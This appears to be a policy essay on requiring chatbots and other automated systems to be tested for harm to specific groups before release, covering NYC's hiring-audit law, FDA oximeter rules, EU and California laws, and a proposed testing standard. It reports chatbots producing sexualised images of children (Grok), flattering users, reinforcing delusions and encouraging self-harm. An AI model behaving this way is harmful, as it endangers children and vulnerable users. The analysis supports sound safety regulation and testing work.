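Ten weeks after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. By November 2024, researchers who searched more widely had found 116 audits, still few for a city with so many large employers.

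The 373 employers without a visible report had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover them, because it applies only if the software's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Two employers can use the same program and only one may need an audit, because it gives the score more weight, which an outsider can't see. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer complied.

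Employers also have a legal reason not to publish audit results. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under federal law, so lawyers may advise employers that ignoring Local Law 144 is less risky than complying. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software's results may really have been that even, but employers with lower ratios may also have kept them private. Some companies may not run an audit at all, to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

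### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Applicants rarely know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

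The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations. The department had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Such weak enforcement makes it cheap for employers to stay silent. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city caught 1 violator in 17 and imposed the maximum for a full year, violators would pay an average of about $32,000 each. The true figure is probably lower, because the city never examined most employers. A discrimination suit can cost an employer far more.

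The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It can improve its searches and its handling of complaints, but the definition of covered software would still let many employers exempt themselves. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes bills that state legislators have proposed to close that loophole.

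### What made each rule strong or weak

The table compares the rules on four points.

| | Who runs the test | Results by group public? | Pass mark for each group? | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oximeters, 2013 guidance | Manufacturer | Rarely | No, only an overall one | FDA, before sale |
| Oximeters, 2025 draft | Manufacturer | Partly, through labels and a planned FDA website | Limits on differences by skin tone | FDA, before sale |
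| AI medical devices | Manufacturer | In a minority of cases | No general one | FDA, before sale |
| Local Law 144 | Auditor hired by the employer | Yes, on the employer's website | No | City, mostly after complaints |

The FDA's main strength is that a manufacturer needs clearance before it can sell a device, so the agency doesn't have to search for companies that have failed to report. New York has to find employers that use the software, establish that the law covers them and then ask for an audit. But the FDA's power over clearance achieved little while the agency asked, in its guidance, for only a couple of dark-skinned volunteers and for everyone's results to be judged together. The 2025 draft would fix that for new devices, but millions of older ones would remain in use.

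An independent auditor should have less reason than a manufacturer to hide a bad result. In New York, however, the employer pays the auditor and usually rents the software from another company, which may not give the auditor full access. The auditor's independence also helps little if the employer never commissions an audit or doesn't publish it.

Requiring publication without a pass mark also gives employers a reason not to publish. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 has met every requirement of Local Law 144 and exposed itself to a lawsuit, while one that posts nothing will probably face no action. A pass mark would remove some of this advantage if the city also checked employers that had published nothing. When there is a pass mark but results aren't published, the public has to trust the regulator. Patients, for example, had little way of knowing that approved oximeters could miss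 low oxygen more often in people like them. Sjoding and colleagues could expose the problem only because hospitals had stored thousands of blood tests alongside the oximeter readings.

None of these testing rules has yet been shown to reduce harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer, less fair or just harder to monitor. Oximeters offer a better chance of finding out, because researchers could repeat Martin and colleagues' study with devices that passed the 2026 standard and see whether the gap in missed low oxygen has narrowed.

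## Proposals to require testing by group before release

New York's hiring law and the FDA's device rules do not cover the chatbots in the recent lawsuits. No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (November 2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants such a law. Several governments have passed or proposed rules on testing or chatbot safety, but few require results by group.

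| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk assessment, and accuracy figures for specific groups |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for the largest online services | Risk assessment |
| Adam's Law, California | Signed, most duties start in July 2027 | Risk assessment for children |
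| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | No assessment, but a ban on offering children chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways |
| GUARD Act, US Congress | Not enacted | A warning that the chatbot is not human, and a ban on companion chatbots for minors |
| Online safety codes, Australia | In force for companion chatbots since March 2026 | Risk assessment and age checks |

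The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring testing by group. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires test data to represent the people the system is for and to be checked for bias. The provider's technical documentation must also state how accurate the system is for specific groups. Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, to identify which groups their use of a system could affect and how it could harm them. But the Act sets no minimum number of test cases and no pass mark, and most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk categories.

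Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to assess the risk of discrimination. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. A separate Colorado law from 2026 requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

The US House passed a package of child safety bills in June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four bills of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

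The GUARD Act, which two senators introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using companion chatbots. A company that complied would have no reason to test how its chatbot treats children, so a child who got past the age check would be using a chatbot that nobody had tested for children. California's AB 1064 would have given companies a reason to test, because they would have had to know how their chatbots might affect a child. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

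### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed a different bill, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A business coalition had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

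From July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because it defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how the company markets them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each, describe its methods, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.

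An independent auditor then checks whether the company complied. The state's attorney general can request the audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. The company has to publish a child safety policy, but not its test results.

The law sets no minimum number of test conversations and no limit on failures. It also defines a child as anyone under 18, so one average can cover all ages and hide a much higher risk to the youngest. An earlier draft would have required companies to assess "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law's risk assessment does not include this.

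Other parts of the law address dangers that ordinary tests miss. By default, children can use a chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, and its memory of earlier conversations is off. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively or discouraging breaks.

The only test with real children that the law explicitly requires is whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Companies must run this test every two years from 2028, but it does not cover what the chatbot tells children.

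### X, Grok and the duty to assess risk before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some checks for harm before release. Under Article 34, very large online platforms must assess certain risks every year, and also before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Outside auditors check the platforms' work, and the companies publish the reports towards the end of the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

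In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Grok produced images of children undressed and in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group CCDH of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's functions in the EU. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December.

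X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports treated protecting minors mostly as checking ages and controlling who could use the platform, which would not help a child whose photograph someone else uploads. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok belonged in the reports.

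The case shows a weakness in the duty, because a platform has to recognise that a new function could be critical before it knows that an assessment is required. If the platform classes a chatbot as a separate service or a minor addition, it may never consider who could be hurt. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, so few employees were in a position to object.

Testers could easily have asked Grok to undress a consenting adult in a photograph. If it had produced the image, they would have known that it lacked a basic safeguard. Running the same test with pictures of children is legally risky, because creating a sexualised image of a child is a crime in many countries, whatever the purpose. In 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers run such tests.

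The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that TikTok did not adequately assess the risk of its recommendations repeatedly showing people similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok can still contest the finding, which came in November 2026, long after hundreds of millions of people had begun using the feed. Companies have a duty to assess such risks in advance, but the Commission has mostly enforced it after people were already using the products.

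The duty will soon apply to ChatGPT, a general chatbot. The Commission added it to the list of very large services at the end of August 2026 (Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*), and the extra obligations start four months after a company receives its notice.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns X and Grok, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

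These commitments do not mention children, people in crisis or any other group. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that they set no deadline for the audits. Whether the auditors check for harm to specific groups will depend largely on the standards they audit against, and the companies can require results by group in those standards. If the standards cover only cyberattacks and weapons, an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot regularly fails suicidal teenagers.

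### Who can test a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model may reach users through both the developer's own chatbot and thousands of other companies' products. Three kinds of tester could look for harm to a group, and each sees something different.

| | Can see | Often cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training methods, unreleased versions, conversations in its own products | How other companies instruct the model, and who their users are |
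| Company that builds on the model | Its own instructions, its users and the finished product | How the developer trained the model, and what will change in the next version |
| Outside body | The product as an ordinary user meets it | Real conversations and unreleased versions, unless a company shares them |

A developer's tests might show that its model never flirts with users who say they are 13. If the maker of a companion app then instructs the model to play a character and never break the illusion, that instruction may override the safeguard, and only a test of the finished app would show it. Adam's Law therefore places the duty to test on the company that offers the chatbot to users. But that company cannot retrain someone else's model, and its test results go out of date when the developer changes the model.

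Raman and colleagues' proposal to share the work between the two companies would suit this case, provided the developer gives its results to its business customers and warns them before an update.

An outside body has the least reason to hide a bad result, but what it checks matters as much as its independence. The auditor under Adam's Law checks whether a company has done what the law requires, so it could find the paperwork complete without ever talking to the chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute had no inside access to ChatGPT for Teens, but it opened accounts, talked to the chatbot and found that parental alerts were missing. Ideally, one body would both check compliance and test the chatbot, with early access to the new version and the right to publish its results.

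### The case for a duty to test

A company pays for its tests, but users and their families bear most of the harm that testing would prevent. This gives the company a reason to test too little, especially for groups that bring in little money.

Voluntary promises help only while a company keeps them. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Competition also discourages safeguards, since teenagers may move to the chatbot with the fewest. A legal duty to test would apply to that chatbot too, so careful companies would lose fewer users to it.

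Users cannot protect themselves by comparing products. A parent can read reviews of how helpful a chatbot is, but cannot test how it responds to 300 suicidal teenagers. When the developer has run that test and keeps the result private, parents have to choose a chatbot without knowing how it performed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that, under such a law, OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before release. That depends on what the law requires. X had a legal duty to assess risk and produced three reports that did not cover Grok. A company could also test ChatGPT for Teens using only single questions from new accounts and truthfully report that it had found little. The evidence supports a duty to run specified tests much more strongly than it supports a general duty to consider risk.

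### Objections and replies

Many objections to chatbot bills are not about testing. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) criticises age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) sums up in its title the Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint about a federal bill. A rule requiring companies to test and publish the results would be compatible with both positions, though other objections do apply to it.

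No company can test every group, because just twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations. But a rule can start with groups for whom a particular behaviour is known to be dangerous, such as children and people with delusions, and groups that discrimination law already protects. Regulators can add others when incident reports or automated searches point to them. The list will always miss someone, as Uber's testers missed a woman pushing a bicycle, but that is a poor reason to leave out groups already known to be at risk.

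Testing costs more, relative to income, for a small company. Suppose a test has 6,000 long conversations, and a clinician who earns $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to read each one. The review would take 1,500 hours and cost $150,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could put a company with five employees out of business. Exempting small companies would be risky, because a start-up with few staff can have millions of young users. It would be better to base the exemption on the number of users, and public test sets would spare each company from writing its own. Adam's Law already lets a company use one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

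It also lets a company reuse an assessment it made for another law, if the two assessments are similar enough. This partly addresses Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of rules. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and a company could have to run slightly different tests for each state. A single federal test would be simpler, but it would need to be at least as strong as the state tests it replaced.

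Delaying a release can also hurt people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This result is self-reported and has no comparison group, but some people would plausibly be worse off without the chatbot. Testing can also delay safety improvements. If a chatbot gives 60,000 dangerous replies a week and an update would halve that number, holding the update for a two-week test allows 60,000 dangerous replies that it would have prevented.

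A rule could reduce this drawback by letting a company withdraw a bad version immediately and release an urgent repair after a shorter test. The argument for hurrying is weaker for a new product, because there is no worse version to replace.

Critics may also fear false assurance, and X's "low risk" rating shows why. A certificate could persuade parents to stop paying attention, or help a company defend itself in court after a superficial test. Publishing the numbers would reduce both risks. Unlike "safe for teens", the statement "We found no failures in 300 conversations of up to 200 messages with simulated 15-year-olds, so the failure rate in such conversations is probably below 1%" is a limited claim that an expert can challenge.

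Free speech law is a serious obstacle in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a requirement in another California law that online services report on the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about speech and pressed them to censor it. Companies could challenge Adam's Law on similar grounds. California could reply that a chatbot's output is the behaviour of a product the company built, whereas the earlier law dealt largely with what other people had posted. Courts have not settled that question. A rule that requires counts of specific events, such as how often the chatbot started a romantic conversation with a child, should be easier to defend than one that requires opinions about harmful content.

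The privacy objection is strongest when a company has to know every user's age. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. For people who download an app, the company will mostly get an age bracket from the phone's operating system, but website users may have to have a face scan or show identification. Testing before release doesn't require age checks, because adults or software can play the part of children. A company needs age checks only if it wants to treat real children differently or measure how they fare after release.

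Companies may also support a testing duty while shaping it to exclude their own products. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot laws that exempt some key products. Adam's Law leaves out customer service bots, some video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants. But a child can confide in a voice assistant too, so a rule based on what a product can do, with no list of exceptions, would be harder to avoid.

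### Staged release as an alternative

A developer could skip most of the testing, release the system to a few users and watch closely. Real users behave in ways testers don't anticipate, and a large trial can reveal very rare failures.

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot to 1% of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 12,000 of these 8 million people. If the new version gives a dangerous reply to 5% of those 12,000, it will endanger 600 people in the first week. A test with 300 realistic conversations of this kind before release would have found about 15 failures without endangering anyone.

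If the version fails one such person in 10,000, the test has a 97% chance of finding nothing, while the trial will produce about one failure in the first week. The developer would still have to notice that failure among millions of conversations. Monitoring is therefore useful for finding failures too rare for tests to catch, but it is a poor substitute for a test that would have caught a common failure.

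### Liability after harm as an alternative

Another option is to let companies decide how to test and make them pay when someone is hurt. Courts do not need a list of groups in advance, and lawyers can obtain internal test results that a company would never publish. The threat of a large payment should also encourage companies to test.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts, after Florida had done so in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The states seek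 court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

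The suits came almost four years after ChatGPT's release, so any protection that results will come too late for the people whose injuries prompted them. Their main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. A company could reduce its risk of facing that claim by promising less about safety, without doing any more testing. It might even test less, because a bad result it failed to act on would be strong evidence against it.

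Liability also encourages too little testing when most harm never leads to a payment. A company that considers only money will run a test if

cost of the test < harm prevented × share of that harm the company would pay for.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million in harm, but victims can prove and recover only 3% of their losses. Testing would save the company $1.5 million in damages, so the company would lose $500,000 by testing, although society as a whole would gain $48 million. State suits can change this calculation because penalties can exceed what individual victims would recover. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), eight states sued OpenAI after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety.

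A small company may be unable to pay damages. Character.AI, which faced several suits over the deaths of teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. Damages cannot deter a company that has no money left to pay them, but a regulator could still have stopped it from releasing an untested version.

Liability works better alongside a testing duty. Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm because a company broke the law can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Skipping the assessment would count against the company in such a suit, which reduces its incentive to avoid learning about harms.

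### What a testing rule could require

Evidence from earlier failures is specific enough to support a rule for chatbots. The table gives one version, with numbers meant as starting points for a regulator to adjust.

| | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Groups | Test four age groups (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults) in each of five situations: suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and romantic role-play. Compare major languages and dialects separately. |
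| Cases | Use 1,000 varied conversations for each of the 20 combinations. To compare two languages or dialects, use at least 2,300 from each. |
| Conditions | Test the finished product on new accounts and on accounts with months of history. Include conversations of 200 messages, users who hide their distress, and children with adult accounts. Have people repeat some of the simulated conversations. |
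| Pass marks | Set them before the test, for each combination and never for the average. Define failure with experts on the group, since romance with a child is a failure and romance with an adult may not be. |
| Publication | Publish the number of conversations and failures for each combination, along with the conditions and the grading rules. Keep the exact prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. |
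| Retesting | Repeat the full test for each new model and a shorter one for each smaller update. |

The age groups match the brackets that operating systems will signal under California law, so a company could later compare its test results with real use. The test should include children under 13 even if the company bans them, because some will use the system anyway.

A pass mark of at most four failures in 1,000 conversations is enough to show that a failure rate is below 1%. So is a pass mark of no failures in 300 conversations, but applying it to all 20 combinations would block nearly every release, including good ones. A good chatbot is much more likely to pass the longer test.

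| | No failures in 300 | Up to 4 failures in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot with a 1% failure rate passes one combination | 5% | 3% |
| Chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate passes one combination | 74% | 99.6% |
| Chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate passes all 20 | 0.2% | 93% |

The fairer rule requires 20,000 conversations instead of 6,000. Automated graders could read all of them, and clinicians could check every conversation the graders flag and a random sample of the rest. The conversations have to be independent, so testers cannot run ten profiles 100 times each. A 1% limit is far too loose for the worst replies, such as encouraging a child to die. One such reply should stop the release until the company has found and fixed the cause.

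Adam's Law requires a new assessment when an update "materially changes" what a chatbot does or how well it does it, and lets the company judge whether it has. OpenAI might not have considered its April 2025 update to GPT-4o a material change, since it expected only modest improvements. Requiring a short test after every update would remove the need for that judgment. With 100 conversations for each combination, a company would almost certainly notice if any group's failure rate had jumped to 5%, because the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.6%. The test should also cover changes to the standing instructions, which can alter a chatbot's behaviour within hours, without new training.
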